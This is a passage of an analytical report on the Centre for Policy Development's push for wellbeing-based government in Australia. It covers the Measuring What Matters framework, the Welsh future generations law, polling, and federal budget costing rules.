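# The Centre for Policy Development on wellbeing frameworks, future generations and long-term government in Australia

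## What is the Centre for Policy Development, and what does it mean by a wellbeing approach to government?

The Centre for Policy Development (CPD) is an independent, not-for-profit Australian policy institute with staff in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Jakarta. It argues that governments should organise their work around the long-term wellbeing of current and future generations. John Menadue, its first chair, and Miriam Lyons, its first executive director, founded it in 2007. CPD says they wanted to counter a preference for short-term fixes in Australian policy making.

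CPD's interest in long-term policy predates its wellbeing work. CPD and the business school of the University of Technology, Sydney, launched *Now for the Long Term*, a report by the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, in Australia. According to the Oxford Martin School, the report examines how societies can manage risks such as climate change, inequality and financial crises when politicians are preoccupied with the short term.

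CPD calls its method "create, connect, convince". Staff research an idea, work with experts and interested parties to turn it into a workable proposal, and then press governments, businesses and communities to adopt it. CPD says it is neither a lobby group nor a campaign body. That description has become a little harder to defend, because by 2025 CPD had joined a coalition for intergenerational fairness and counted as one of its achievements a provision it had advocated that was included in a private member's bill.

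The Centre for Policy Development (CPD) gets its money from foundations, individuals, businesses and governments. Its *Funding Policy* lets donors sponsor events, fellowships and research programs but not publications, and no donor can change or veto what CPD publishes. The policy caps any single donor's share of the budget at 30 per cent, but only as a target, and CPD names its donors unless a donor forbids it.

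### The Wellbeing Government Initiative

On 1 June 2022, days after a federal election, the Centre for Policy Development (CPD) announced a multi-year project to build wellbeing into government decisions at every level (*Wellbeing Government Initiative*, 2022). Warwick Smith led the work, and Katherine Trebeck, a co-founder of the international Wellbeing Economy Alliance, joined as strategic adviser. Cressida Gaukroger, a senior policy adviser who later headed the initiative, was lead author of its founding report. The economist Akwasi Ampofo and the program director Toby Phillips worked on the report with her.

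The "connect" part of the method consists largely of closed roundtables. CPD held one in May 2022, before the public launch, and had held seven by the end of 2025. The guests are mostly senior officials from central agencies, the departments that coordinate the rest of government (Treasury, Finance, Prime Minister and Cabinet, and their state counterparts). The participant list for the 1 May 2025 meeting, in the Centre for Policy Development's *Sixth Wellbeing Government Roundtable* (2025), includes deputy secretaries from the Commonwealth Treasury and from Prime Minister and Cabinet, the head of Victoria's treasury department, the Chief Statistician, and officials from all six states and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT).

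The guest list in the Centre for Policy Development's *Stakeholder Roundtable Two* (2022) includes people with roles in both CPD and government, such as Sam Mostyn, who then chaired CPD's board and the federal government's Women's Economic Equality Taskforce.

In April 2023 Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, described how Wales had put its future generations law into practice. By 28 November 2025 the topic had narrowed to what the Centre for Policy Development's *Prevention Investment* (2025) calls preventive investment, meaning money spent early so that governments spend less on treatment and crisis services later. A member of the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic advisory body, was listed for the November event.

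These lists show that CPD has access few similar policy institutes can match, but its influence is harder to establish. CPD says it "helped to shape" Measuring What Matters, the national wellbeing framework that the government released in July 2023. But the roundtables run under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets officials speak freely, but it also means outsiders cannot trace a policy change to a roundtable.

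### What makes an approach a wellbeing approach

Every government can claim to care about wellbeing, and health and welfare departments work on it daily. CPD therefore needs a definition that picks out something more than good intentions. Gaukroger, Ampofo and colleagues (2022), in *Redefining progress*, give three features:

- **Holistic.** Many things contribute to a good life, so officials look for causes and remedies across departmental boundaries.
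- **Long-term.** Governments commit to outcomes that take longer than an election cycle to arrive.
- **Future-focused.** People not yet born count too, which in practice means planning ahead and protecting the environment.

The Centre illustrates the approach with a violence reduction unit set up in Glasgow in 2005. Its staff treated knife crime as a public health problem, and police worked with schools, doctors and social workers to offer housing help, training and jobs to the people most likely to offend. Governments use different names for the approach, but the choice of name matters little. Bhutan refers to happiness, Canada to quality of life, Ecuador to *buen vivir* (good living), and New South Wales to outcomes.

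A wellbeing approach needs more than gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up the market value of what an economy produces and counts a dollar spent on cleaning up harm the same as a dollar spent on anything else. Gaukroger and her co-authors quote Robert F. Kennedy's 1968 complaint that the national product includes "air pollution and cigarette advertising" and leaves out the health of children. They would keep GDP as one measure among several, as would many of the governments they looked at, since 12 of 21 frameworks include a macroeconomic domain.

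Their objection to ordinary fiscal analysis is more specific and, on the whole, stronger. Cost-benefit analysis converts outcomes into dollars, so analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot price, such as social connection. Each department also has its own budget. An education department has little reason to spend more to improve children's health, because the gain would appear in another minister's results.

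### Does the public want it?

CPD claims a popular mandate for a wellbeing approach to government, based on polling it has commissioned from Essential Research since 2015 on what Australians think government is for. *Purpose of Government Pulse* (Moore and Hammerle 2025) reports that in January 2025, 76 per cent of respondents agreed that the population's wellbeing "should be the top consideration in government decision making, above other concerns", while 8 per cent disagreed. Agreement was 87 per cent among people aged 55 and over and 64 per cent among those aged 18 to 34.

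The respondents come from online panels that pay small incentives, and Essential weights the answers by age, gender, location, education and past vote. Each wave from October 2017 to December 2023 had between 1,025 and 1,141 respondents, according to the Centre for Policy Development's *2024 Purpose of Government Pulse* (2024). Samples of that size have a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, before allowing for weighting. Agreement was 70 per cent in 2021 and 80 per cent in December 2023, so the rise looks real, but the later fall to 76 per cent could be mostly noise.

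The bigger problem is that respondents were asked to approve of wellbeing without being told of anything they would have to give up for it. Moore and Hammerle then paraphrase the result as support for putting wellbeing "ahead of short-term political or economic goals", but those words were not in the statement respondents saw, which did not mention the long term either.

When another question in the same poll asked people to choose one primary purpose of government, the most popular answer, at 31 per cent, was ensuring a decent standard of living. Improving overall wellbeing has become less popular since early 2022, when 32 per cent chose it. Among the youngest group, 16 per cent chose creating opportunities for children and future generations, compared with 3 per cent of the oldest. Australians are well disposed towards wellbeing as a goal, but the poll gives little reason to think they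 would put future people ahead of present needs.

### The survey of 21 frameworks

*Redefining progress*, published in August 2022, is the research base for most of what CPD has proposed since. It reviewed 21 government wellbeing frameworks from the previous half-century and sorted its findings into four elements: measuring wellbeing, using the measurements to choose policies, embedding the approach across institutions, and holding governments to account for progress. Most governments had measured wellbeing, but few had done much more.

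Nearly all the wellbeing frameworks cover environment, health, education and income, despite their different origins. Bhutan's comes from Buddhist thought, Ecuador's from Indigenous philosophy and Wales's from United Nations work on sustainable development. The frameworks differ far more in their number of indicators (the statistics that track each aspect of wellbeing), from 10 in the smallest to 152 in Italy's.

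A government with a few dozen wellbeing indicators has to decide whether to combine them into an index or show them separately on a dashboard. An index gives a single score that is easy to report and compare with GDP. Most recent frameworks are dashboards, mainly because nobody has a good way to set the weights that an index needs.

A made-up example shows how much hangs on those weights. Suppose two regions have these scores out of 100:

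| | Health | Income | Housing | Index, equal weights | Index, health weighted one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Region B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 56.7 | 55 |

Region B ranks higher when health, income and housing are weighted equally. If health gets half the weight and income and housing get a quarter each, Region A ranks higher, even though neither region has changed.

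Equal weights sound neutral, and Luxembourg and Canada use them. Gaukroger and colleagues point out that it would be "a staggering coincidence" if every indicator really mattered equally. Income and housing also tend to move together, so an index that gives each of them a third may be counting material comfort twice. Then there is the matter of scale. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one, which is a reason to enter the logarithm of income in place of income itself, so that each doubling counts the same. (The authors call this the Easterlin paradox. That is a slip. The paradox concerns average happiness failing to rise with national income over time, and the effect they describe is diminishing marginal utility.)

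Bhutan gives objective indicators more weight than subjective ones because it considers the data more reliable. A proposed Australian index would use weights set by communities. Gaukroger and her colleagues want both an index and a dashboard, as in Britain, where the charity Carnegie UK calculates an index from the official statisticians' dashboard. That seems sensible, though a dashboard does not remove the need for weighting. A minister who uses one to choose between a health program and a housing program still has to weigh one program against the other, but the weights remain unstated.

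A wellbeing approach also involves choosing between objective and subjective measures. Objective measures include life expectancy, crime rates and school attainment, while subjective measures come from asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. In China and India, early economic growth raised incomes, education and health, but informal safety nets weakened and some measures of life satisfaction fell slightly, which objective statistics alone would not have shown.

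But people adapt to good and bad events, and their reported satisfaction tends to drift back to a set point. One Australian index of personal wellbeing stayed roughly level for 20 years, through the Black Summer bushfires and the pandemic. A treasury cannot learn much about whether a program worked from a measure that barely changes during a pandemic. Surveys written for adults also leave out children. Most governments that measure wellbeing include subjective wellbeing as one item among many objective ones, and CPD recommends the same.

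Measuring wellbeing changes little by itself. German officials, for example, have made little attempt to use their dashboard in policy. The Australian Bureau of Statistics ran a dashboard called Measures of Australia's Progress from 2002 but stopped updating it after budget cuts. At about the same time, Treasury abandoned a wellbeing framework it had written for its own staff.

The authors found practice weakest in using statistics to make decisions. Their best example of this step is a 2018 plan to regenerate eastern Porirua, a deprived and overcrowded part of a New Zealand city. Analysts costed four options, and in every one the fiscal and economic benefits fell short of the cost. When they added a dollar value for gains in wellbeing, including the better health that comes with warm, dry housing, the project's benefits exceeded its cost. The most ambitious option, to demolish and rebuild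 all the public housing, scored best on the qualitative criteria, but the analysts did not choose it because they judged that the extra money would do more good elsewhere. The government committed NZ$1.5 billion over 25 years to the regeneration.

The whole result depended on the dollar values given to wellbeing, and a motivated analyst could choose values to suit. But leaving wellbeing out of the analysis amounts to valuing it at zero. Together, these points are a reason to publish one set of values and require every department to use it.

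Analysts can also measure benefits in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs, instead of dollars. One WELLBY is one point on a ten-point wellbeing scale for one person for one year. A program that raised the wellbeing of 1,000 people by half a point for two years would produce 1,000 WELLBYs. If the program cost $2 million, each WELLBY would cost $2,000, and a treasury could compare that with the cost per WELLBY of other programs.

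*Redefining progress* gives less detail on how to embed a wellbeing approach and hold government accountable for it. It recommends a central unit to check proposals, training for senior as well as junior officials, and scrutiny from outside the government. It warns that without these, "wellbeing" could become a form to fill in or a phrase that ambitious executives put in funding bids.

### Wales

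Wales is the only country where Gaukroger's team found all four elements working together, and it got there after several failures. The law that created the Welsh Assembly in 1998 included a duty to promote sustainable development. Ministers first tried to teach people to live differently. Four years later government itself had not changed, partly because nobody was clear what the duty was meant to achieve. In 2004 ministers switched to a list of concrete actions, such as more renewable energy, but the scheme stalled, partly because people saw it as a threat to thousands of steel jobs. In 2007 the Assembly made sustainable development the "central organising principle" of government. But in 2010 the Wales Audit Office reported that officials were ticking boxes, and that ministers and senior civil servants treated the principle as one of several competing priorities.

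The response was the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which sets seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. The Act defines each goal. "A prosperous Wales", for example, means a low-carbon economy that respects environmental limits, has a skilled population and offers decent work, so a plan that raises output by burning more coal would not meet this goal. Each public body, from ministers to health boards and park authorities, must publish objectives that maximise its contribution to all seven goals, and must take "all reasonable steps" to meet those objectives.

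The Act also has five ways of working, which are rules about how officials should reach a decision:

- **Long-term:** balance present needs against the need to safeguard later ones.
- **Prevention:** act before problems occur or get worse.
- **Integration:** check how one objective affects the others, and affects other bodies' objectives.
- **Collaboration:** work with other bodies and people who can help.
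- **Involvement:** bring in people with an interest in the goals, and make sure they reflect the area's diversity.

Cardiff's transport strategy shows how the rules work in practice. The council brought in a public health consultant on secondment to lead it. The consultant's team began with health rather than congestion, where transport planners usually start, and directed investment in walking, cycling and public transport to the neighbourhoods with the lowest life expectancy and the dirtiest air. Doctors gained the power to prescribe bicycles. An independent commissioner monitors how public bodies apply the Act.

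### Do the cases show cause?

Gaukroger and colleagues present Bhutan and Wales as successes. They write that Bhutan has grown strongly since it adopted Gross National Happiness in 1972, without harming the environment or equality. As evidence, they say that poverty fell from 32 to 10.2 per cent in a decade, life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1972, and forest covers 72.9 per cent of the country.

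This evidence doesn't compare Bhutan with a similar country that had no such policy, and life expectancy rose in most poor countries over the same half-century. Poverty can fall while the gap between rich and poor widens, so the poverty figure doesn't show whether Bhutan became more equal. The king coined the phrase in the early 1970s, but Bhutan did not run its first happiness survey until 2008, too late for the measurements to explain most of the gains. The environmental record is better evidence because it includes particular decisions that reflect the principle. The government shut polluting mines and turned down revenue from mountaineering.

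The Welsh evidence is also about decisions. Roads' share of the infrastructure budget fell from two thirds to one third after a change of approach that began in 2019, and the Act plausibly had a good deal to do with that. Neither the road budget nor the Cardiff strategy shows whether people in Wales are healthier or better off as a result.

The evidence is thinner than it appears for the broader claim in *Redefining progress* that a framework missing any of the four elements is much less likely to bring lasting change. Only one country had all four. Wales has also had little political change, which the paper gives as a reason its framework lasted, and Bhutan's survives because the king's authority binds every government. Australia has neither advantage. The sample includes only governments that adopted a framework, so it would miss any country that improved health and housing without one.

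The paper acknowledges much of this. It says that there is no such thing as "global best practice", only emerging practice, and that without a counterfactual it can be impossible to prove that a wellbeing policy caused an improvement. The second claim may be too pessimistic, because researchers could track the same outcomes in Wales and in comparable English regions before and after 2015. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, but it would still provide a test that a survey of cases cannot.

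The Welsh failures may be the report's best evidence. Wales is a small country that tried several designs in a row, so much stayed constant between attempts, and the failures suggest that a general duty achieves very little without clear goals and someone checking. Even here, the standard of evidence changes between schemes. Auditors and an outside reviewer judged the 2007 scheme, but for the 2015 Act, Gaukroger and her colleagues rely heavily on case studies from the office of the commissioner whose job is to promote it.

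## How did CPD try to shape Measuring What Matters, and what became of it?

Measuring What Matters had two abandoned predecessors, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) dashboard Measures of Australia's Progress and Treasury's framework for its own staff. In 2012 Treasury praised the dashboard as "ahead of its time". On 5 June 2014 the ABS announced that it would stop the dashboard to save money, but would resume it if someone funded it. The Australian National Audit Office's 2025 audit, *Treasury's design and implementation of the Measuring What Matters framework*, is the source for this history and the fullest independent account of what followed.

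Treasury wrote its wellbeing framework in 2004 and revised it in 2011. It listed five matters for officials to consider: people's opportunities, how those opportunities are distributed, whether they will last, how much risk people bear, and how complicated their choices are. The framework gradually fell out of use. Treasury had promised in its mission statement since 1997 to "improve the wellbeing of the Australian people", but the phrase last appeared in its annual report for 2017–18. A year later Treasury described its purpose as supporting decisions "for the good of the Australian people", which included economic growth.

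### From promise to framework

According to The Point (2025), Jim Chalmers, now Treasurer, first suggested measuring what matters in 2020, at an event run by the Australia Institute, a think tank. Labor included the idea in its April 2022 economic plan, which promised a budget "that measures progress and wellbeing". CPD launched its Wellbeing Government Initiative that June, after the election, so the initiative cannot have prompted the promise.

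The October 2022 budget devoted a chapter to the plan. Treasury started from the wellbeing framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That framework allows comparison between countries, but Treasury judged that it did not fit Australian circumstances well enough.

Between October 2022 and January 2023 Treasury asked the public how to adapt the OECD's framework, and received 165 submissions. It opened a second round from 14 April to 26 May 2023 to test five draft themes. The auditors counted 283 submissions in total and 71 meetings with at least 65 stakeholders. In the second round, 54 of the 71 respondents who answered the question said the themes resonated with them. Some of those who said no wanted more emphasis on the environment or objected to the emphasis on economic growth.

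The government released the framework on 21 July 2023. By then Treasury had added a theme called Secure and turned a draft theme, Inclusive, into a consideration that applies to every theme.

### What CPD asked for

*Measuring What Matters* (2023), the Centre for Policy Development's submission to Treasury, argued that a country has to decide what it is working towards before it can measure progress. It called for national wellbeing goals, which it distinguished from "domain headings" such as health or safety. A goal should describe the future people want in enough detail to guide a decision, but not so narrowly that it becomes a short-term target. As examples, CPD pointed to the Welsh goals and Scotland's national outcomes, one of which reads "We live in communities that are inclusive, empowered, resilient and safe".

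CPD used safety as an example of why a broad heading is not enough. Nearly everyone wants to be safe, but to one person that means more police, while to another it means better transport, less domestic violence or protection from bushfires. The label "safety" doesn't specify which of these an indicator should cover. CPD added that wellbeing indicators change slowly, so officials can rarely use them to judge a particular policy.

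CPD's argument about indicators is sound, but its claim that goals do better needs more support. CPD's appendix reproduces the Welsh definitions, and the full entry for cohesive communities is "Attractive, safe, viable and well-connected". That would give an official little help in choosing between two programs. Other Welsh definitions are more exacting, so the usefulness of goals depends heavily on how well a government writes them.

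CPD proposed a national conversation to find the goals. This public campaign would include town hall meetings, kitchen-table discussions and citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. CPD also wanted the government to recruit "champions" to take the discussion into their own communities, as Wales did with 150 volunteers. It expected that people would think harder about their answers, and that a framework with a public following would be more likely to survive a change of government.

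CPD also wanted the government to seek out people who do not usually answer consultations. When the Australian Capital Territory opened a website for comments on its own framework, it heard mostly from the "usual suspects". The territory also paid people to take part, and the Victorian Council of Social Service gave supermarket vouchers to participants in a listening tour. CPD recommended working through community organisations, particularly with First Nations people, who have reason to distrust the state.

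The history of Measures of Australia's Progress counts against the claim that consultation makes a framework last. CPD notes that the ABS ran a social media campaign and enlisted prominent Australians to consult on that series. The ABS still dropped it when money ran short. CPD could answer that the campaign was too small, and it did urge the government to go further, but the episode suggests that secure funding matters at least as much as public involvement.

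CPD asked for prompt data, breakdowns by place and population group, some consistency between states, freedom to revise the indicators, and placeholders for subjects that nobody could yet measure well. Iceland, for instance, keeps a place in its framework for social capital (roughly, the value of people's ties to one another), although it has no clear way to measure it.

CPD also advised the government not to hurry. July 2023, it suggested, could be the time to publish a plan for the work ahead.

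### How the framework works

Measuring What Matters has five themes: healthy, secure, sustainable, cohesive and prosperous. The themes are divided into 12 dimensions, which contain 49 of the 50 key indicators. The remaining indicator, overall life satisfaction, does not belong to any dimension. Many indicators use more than one statistic, so the dashboard draws on about 75 metrics from 19 organisations, and the ABS supplies 48 of those metrics.

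The theme "secure", for example, includes a dimension about financial security and access to housing. One of its indicators, "making ends meet", has two metrics: the share of households that had a cash flow problem in the past year, and the share that could not raise $2,000 when they needed it.

The first dashboard marked indicators as improved, stable or deteriorated. In Treasury's *Release of national wellbeing framework* (2023), the government reported that 20 had improved over recent decades and 12 had deteriorated, while the rest showed little change or mixed results.

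Life satisfaction shows how a survey answer becomes a national trend. The ABS asks people aged 15 and over to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and averages the answers. The results in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *General Social Survey* (2026) are:

| Survey year | Everyone | Aged 15–24 | Aged 25–34 | Aged 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
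| 2019 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 2020 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |

Average life satisfaction fell by half a point in 11 years, and by nearly a full point among people aged 25 to 34. CPD asked for breakdowns by group to capture this sort of difference, which the national figure doesn't show. But the table has only four readings, one of them from the first year of the pandemic, and it doesn't show whether rents, loneliness or something else caused the decline. Treasury assessed every other indicator and its data source before including it in the framework, but the auditors found that it had not done this for life satisfaction.

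### What CPD got

| CPD's request | What the government did |
| --- | --- |
| Set goals before choosing indicators | Published themes, each with a short description, and indicators together |
| Hold a national conversation | Ran two rounds of submissions; did not take up a later Treasury option for a conversation |
| Seek out and pay participants | Relied on written submissions and stakeholder meetings |
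| Use July 2023 to publish a plan | Published the whole framework, as a "first step" |
| Collect timely data | Funded an annual survey in 2024 |
| Break results down by group | Funded a larger survey sample in 2024 |
| Leave room to revise indicators | Called the framework "living", but set conditions for changes |

The government was much more receptive to CPD's ideas about statistics than to its ideas about public participation. The framework's theme descriptions do partly resemble goals. "Secure", for example, describes people living in peace and safety, with stable finances and somewhere to live, which is at least as specific as the Welsh goal on cohesive communities. But the Welsh goals have more force because public bodies must set objectives that serve them, while no Australian department has to act on the description of "secure".

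CPD nonetheless welcomed the release warmly. In CPD's *Wellbeing framework supports economy that works for people* (2023), Warwick Smith, then director of its Wellbeing Initiative, called the framework "a substantial, sensible and urgent step" and said its "detail and direction" would fill gaps in traditional measures. A few months earlier, CPD had told Treasury that indicators alone give policy makers little direction, yet the government's framework consisted mostly of indicators. Smith looked forward to improvements "in dialogue with the Australian people" but did not mention the missing goals. CPD depends on access to officials, which gave it an obvious reason to be polite when the framework was released.

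CPD renewed its call for a national conversation in a 2024 paper. Treasury had already included a "National Conversation" among the options for further consultation it gave the Treasurer in October 2023. The conversation did not go ahead. Treasury said the idea "can be pursued at a later date when MWM is more mature". CPD thinks the conversation should come first, because it was meant to decide what the framework should be for.

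### Did CPD help to shape it?

CPD's claim to have "helped to shape" the framework is hard to check, as any outside group's would be, partly because Treasury kept poor records. The Australian National Audit Office found that Treasury had not documented how feedback led it to choose or change themes and indicators. Treasury's log of the 71 meetings links to notes for only 32. Treasury could explain why it had left out suggested indicators on suicide, food security, and soil and water quality, but had no record of its reasons for leaving out oral health or spirituality.

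Some circumstantial evidence suggests that CPD had influence. Treasury's proposed "National Conversation" had the same name as CPD's. Treasury also spoke to the Welsh commissioner about the perverse incentives that measurement can create, and CPD had brought Sophie Howe, the first holder of that office, before Australian officials in 2023. But the phrase "national conversation" is common, and records show that Treasury itself met with 12 international organisations. The commitment came from Labor and the starting structure from the OECD. CPD may well have influenced officials' thinking, but no independent evidence ties a particular theme, indicator or decision to its work.

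### What the auditors found

The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online policy library, posted the Auditor-General's report on 26 May 2025. The auditors judged the framework's design and the arrangements for implementing it "largely effective". Treasury had researched foreign frameworks, consulted widely and checked with other agencies that the indicators were practical. But Treasury had no way to tell whether the framework was meeting its purpose, which was to give a fuller picture of social progress and help government set and communicate its priorities.

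Treasury told the auditors that it evaluates the framework through annual dashboard updates, a Statement every three years and work to improve the indicators. All of these could succeed even if ministers ignored the results. Treasury could track the framework's effect on policy only when another agency asked it for advice, and it gave the auditors three examples: Home Affairs had asked how the framework could inform its work on measuring community cohesion, Social Services had considered it when developing outcomes for its early years strategy, and a Treasury taskforce on entrenched disadvantage had used it in a data toolkit.

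The auditors recommended that Treasury monitor and evaluate how departments take up the framework, and arrange to produce the next Statement. Treasury agreed to both.

The audit also shows how efforts to get departments to use the framework lost momentum. In December 2023 Treasury circulated a draft guide to using it in policy work. Officials from other agencies liked the style, but warned that "without a clear requirement or incentive" few people would use it. Treasury passed this on in January 2024 to the Treasurer's office, which told it to concentrate on data. Treasury put the guide back under review and paused work on the accompanying training. The committee of agencies did not meet again until December 2024. In the meantime the government had asked for a new strategy, due in 2025, for building the framework into policy design.

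There is also a technical obstacle. The Australian Centre for Evaluation, the federal government's evaluation unit, advised in October 2023 that the limits of national data make smaller programs hard to evaluate, and that analysts have little basis for saying what caused most of the wellbeing indicators to change. It suggested starting with a few key programs that directly affect the indicators. This advice is close to CPD's point that wellbeing indicators are poor tools for judging particular policies. Requiring every proposal to cite the dashboard would not solve that problem.

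In April 2023 Treasury ranked foreign frameworks by their effect on policy. Iceland, India and Germany were at the bottom because their frameworks mainly set a vision and monitored progress towards it. New Zealand, which had written wellbeing into its budget law, was near the top, and Wales was first. Treasury never decided how far up this scale Australia should aim. Judging by the audit, Measuring What Matters belonged near the bottom in early 2025, probably a little below Britain, which had at least published optional guidance for officials.

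### Critics and replies

The first complaint was that much of the data was old. Treasury told the Treasurer in October 2023 that the public reception had been positive overall, and that most of the criticism concerned gaps and delays. Ministers conceded in Treasury's *Measuring What Matters bolstered by the ABS* (2024) that there were "still too many holes in this data" and that some of it was "still far too old".

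At the 2023 launch, the government counted greater trust in others among the country's gains, but it was relying on the 2020 General Social Survey, taken during the pandemic. In that survey, the latest then available, 61 per cent of people agreed that most people can be trusted, up from 55 per cent in 2019. By the next survey, in 2025, the figure had fallen to 50 per cent.

Another criticism concerns the consultation. Sollis and Campbell (2025), in an article for The Conversation that NZCity reposted, asked how much a poor process was to blame for the wellbeing agenda "apparently falling by the wayside". The audit partly supports them. Treasury's principles recommend 10 to 16 weeks when it is seeking ideas, but the second round lasted six. Treasury replied that it was only "checking direction", for which six to ten weeks is enough, although its consultation pack had also invited suggestions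 for indicators. Treasury met five of the 115 non-government organisations listed as possible invitees in a February 2023 draft plan. Another 53 sent written submissions.

A rushed consultation could explain why few Australians feel attached to the framework, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress inside government. The audit attributes that more directly to the absence of any requirement on departments and to the Treasurer's office putting data first.

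The Australia Institute's criticism concerns how the government uses Measuring What Matters. The Point reported a leading economist's view that the government had made a mess of a noble ambition. It contrasted Australia with New Zealand, where the government linked its indicators to policy and spending and put more money into areas that were lagging. The business news site Capital Brief observed that the 2025 update came out with little fuss.

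Ministers respond that they have strengthened the framework. Smith has argued the same, though he is not a detached observer, because he ran CPD's wellbeing work when the framework came out. They are right about the data, as the funding and the new survey show. But the Australia Institute's criticism is that the numbers do not change what the government does, and better data does not address that.

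### The framework since 2024

Most of the new money went to the ABS. According to Treasury's *Measuring what matters to deliver better outcomes* (2024), the government committed $14.8 million to run the General Social Survey every year, with a larger sample and new questions, and moved the dashboard from Treasury to the ABS. Treasury expected the changes to raise the number of metrics with new data each year from 40 to 64, out of 75. On 6 May 2026, the ABS released the survey's first results since 2020.

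The 15 September 2025 edition of the Australian Bureau of Statistics' dashboard, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), updated 44 of the 50 indicator pages, 35 of them with new headline figures. In Treasury's *Release of updated Measuring What Matters dashboard* (2025), ministers pointed to slower rent growth and more land and water set aside for conservation, but also to a marked fall in the share of Australians who feel safe when they consider world events. The Centre for Policy Development's *New Measuring What Matters data a key ingredient* (2025) puts that share at 91 per cent in 2005, 62 per cent in 2024 and 51 per cent in 2025.

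CPD's response to that edition was firmer than its welcome two years earlier. Its chief executive, Andrew Hudson, praised the more timely data but cited the audit and called for a move from measurement to action. CPD then matched several trends with policies it already supported. For instance, it offered its plan for universal early education as a remedy for the fall in the share of children developmentally on track, from 55.4 per cent in 2018 to 52.9 per cent in 2024. The plan may be good, but the decline is not evidence that it would work better than extra health visits or higher family payments.

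The second Statement is meant to examine the trends in more depth. Treasury promised it for 2026 and said it would include results from the new survey. The bureau released those results in May, but the Statement does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

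## What would CPD change in budgets and the public service?

More up-to-date data has not given Australian departments a reason to act on Measuring What Matters. CPD anticipated this problem before the government's first budget, when Gaukroger and Trebeck (2022) treated measurement as a starting point in *Principles for an effective wellbeing budget*. They wanted the government to set goals, pay for research into the causes of poor outcomes, and then rewrite the budget rules so that ministers' bids would compete on how much they would contribute to those goals. Treasury could publish each budget measure's expected effect on wellbeing beside its cost.

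In its later papers, CPD attributes short-term decisions to three causes. First, budget rules charge a department for the full upfront cost of a program and give it no credit for later savings. Second, those savings often go to another department. Third, officials answer for their own department's results, so they gain little by improving another's. The first claim is easy to check because the Department of Finance has released the rules under freedom of information law.

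### What the federal rules require

The Department of Finance's *Budget Process Operational Rules* (2023) took effect on 18 December 2023 and bind every department unless the Prime Minister or Cabinet agrees otherwise. They govern new policy proposals, the formal bids that departments make for money or authority. Four of the rules matter most here:

- A proposal that worsens the budget needs an offset, meaning an equal saving somewhere else. Costed election promises are exempt, and the Prime Minister can excuse others.
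- The offset must cover the cost within the budget year and the forward estimates, the three years after it.
- If costs start late or change materially after that, officials must cost the proposal for up to ten years.
- "In almost all cases, only first round effects will be considered in costings."

The Parliamentary Budget Office (2017), which costs policies for members of Parliament, explains that first-round effects are those that come through the people, businesses or organisations a policy directly affects. CPD quotes the fourth rule without its first four words, but it is right on the substance. Departments may discuss large second-round effects in a proposal once Finance or Treasury has considered the assumptions. Ministers can therefore read about later savings, but those savings hardly ever reduce the offset.

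Some less prominent budget rules support CPD's case. A department can ask others that would benefit from a program to share its cost. But if the benefit is a fall in unemployment claims, the department that pays those claims could not keep the savings it helped to fund. It cannot move the unspent money to another program, and lower estimates caused by changing demand do not generally count as an offset.

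The rules also list "measuring what matters" as one of five objectives for budget decisions, but they say only that departments "can" use the framework when they develop policy, whereas gender analysis is compulsory for every proposal. In the rules, the government says it intends to write wellbeing goals for departments to follow once the framework is better established. CPD had asked Treasury for such goals earlier that year and was still asking in 2025.

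### Counting savings in other departments

In the Centre for Policy Development's *Banking the benefits* (2024), Gaukroger and Toby Phillips propose that officials also count second-round fiscal effects when they cost a policy. These are the savings or costs that follow when a policy changes demand for government services. For example, if better housing keeps people out of hospital, the saving on hospital care is a second-round effect of the housing program.

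Gaukroger sets out the reasoning in *Better budgeting* (The Policymaker, 2024). A department has to fund a new program from its existing budget, so prevention competes for money with services for people who need help today. Prevention looks expensive because the costing leaves out what the government would save later, when fewer people need help. If most of the savings would go to other departments, the departments may agree that a program is worthwhile but disagree over who should pay, and that dispute often stops the program. Leaving out later effects also makes some harmful policies look cheap. A cut to children's services, for example, might save money this year but increase spending on courts and unemployment payments later.

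CPD wants three changes to the rules:

- Count second-round fiscal effects in formal costings when officials can establish and secure them with a high degree of confidence.
- Extend the costing period from ten years to as many as 25.
- Build the skills to estimate these effects, track what happens, and keep them separate from second-round *economic* effects, such as faster growth or changes in prices.

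The last distinction matters because so many things affect the economy at once that analysts struggle to isolate one program's contribution. Official costings already include some indirect effects on the budget. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Adjust fuel excise* (2025), which costed a cut of 25 cents a litre, estimated how lower inflation would reduce social security payments that rise with prices, but left out the wider effects on economic activity. Those payments follow prices automatically. CPD wants costings to include effects that depend on evidence about how people's lives change, which is a much bigger step.

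An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose the Department of Education wants $50 million a year for two years to help struggling students finish school. From the third year, the Department of Social Services saves $10 million a year on unemployment payments and the Department of Health saves $6 million a year on mental health care. Ignoring inflation and interest, the totals are:

| Period | Cost to Education | Savings elsewhere | Net effect on budget | Net effect if savings are half the forecast |
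| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | $100m | $32m | −$68m | −$84m |
| 10 years | $100m | $128m | +$28m | −$36m |
| 25 years | $100m | $368m | +$268m | +$84m |

Under the present rules, Education has to find $100 million. If officials counted the savings, they could tell ministers that the program would more than pay for itself within ten years. But Education would still have to find $68 million, because the offset must cover the first four years. The three changes in CPD's summary would not alter that requirement, so Cabinet would also have to relax it, or exempt each program separately, before most preventive programs could be funded from their own savings.

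The social enterprise network SECNA reports in *Banking the benefits*, its notice about CPD's paper, that organisations able to show savings to the New South Wales government have often run into the same restriction.

### The case against

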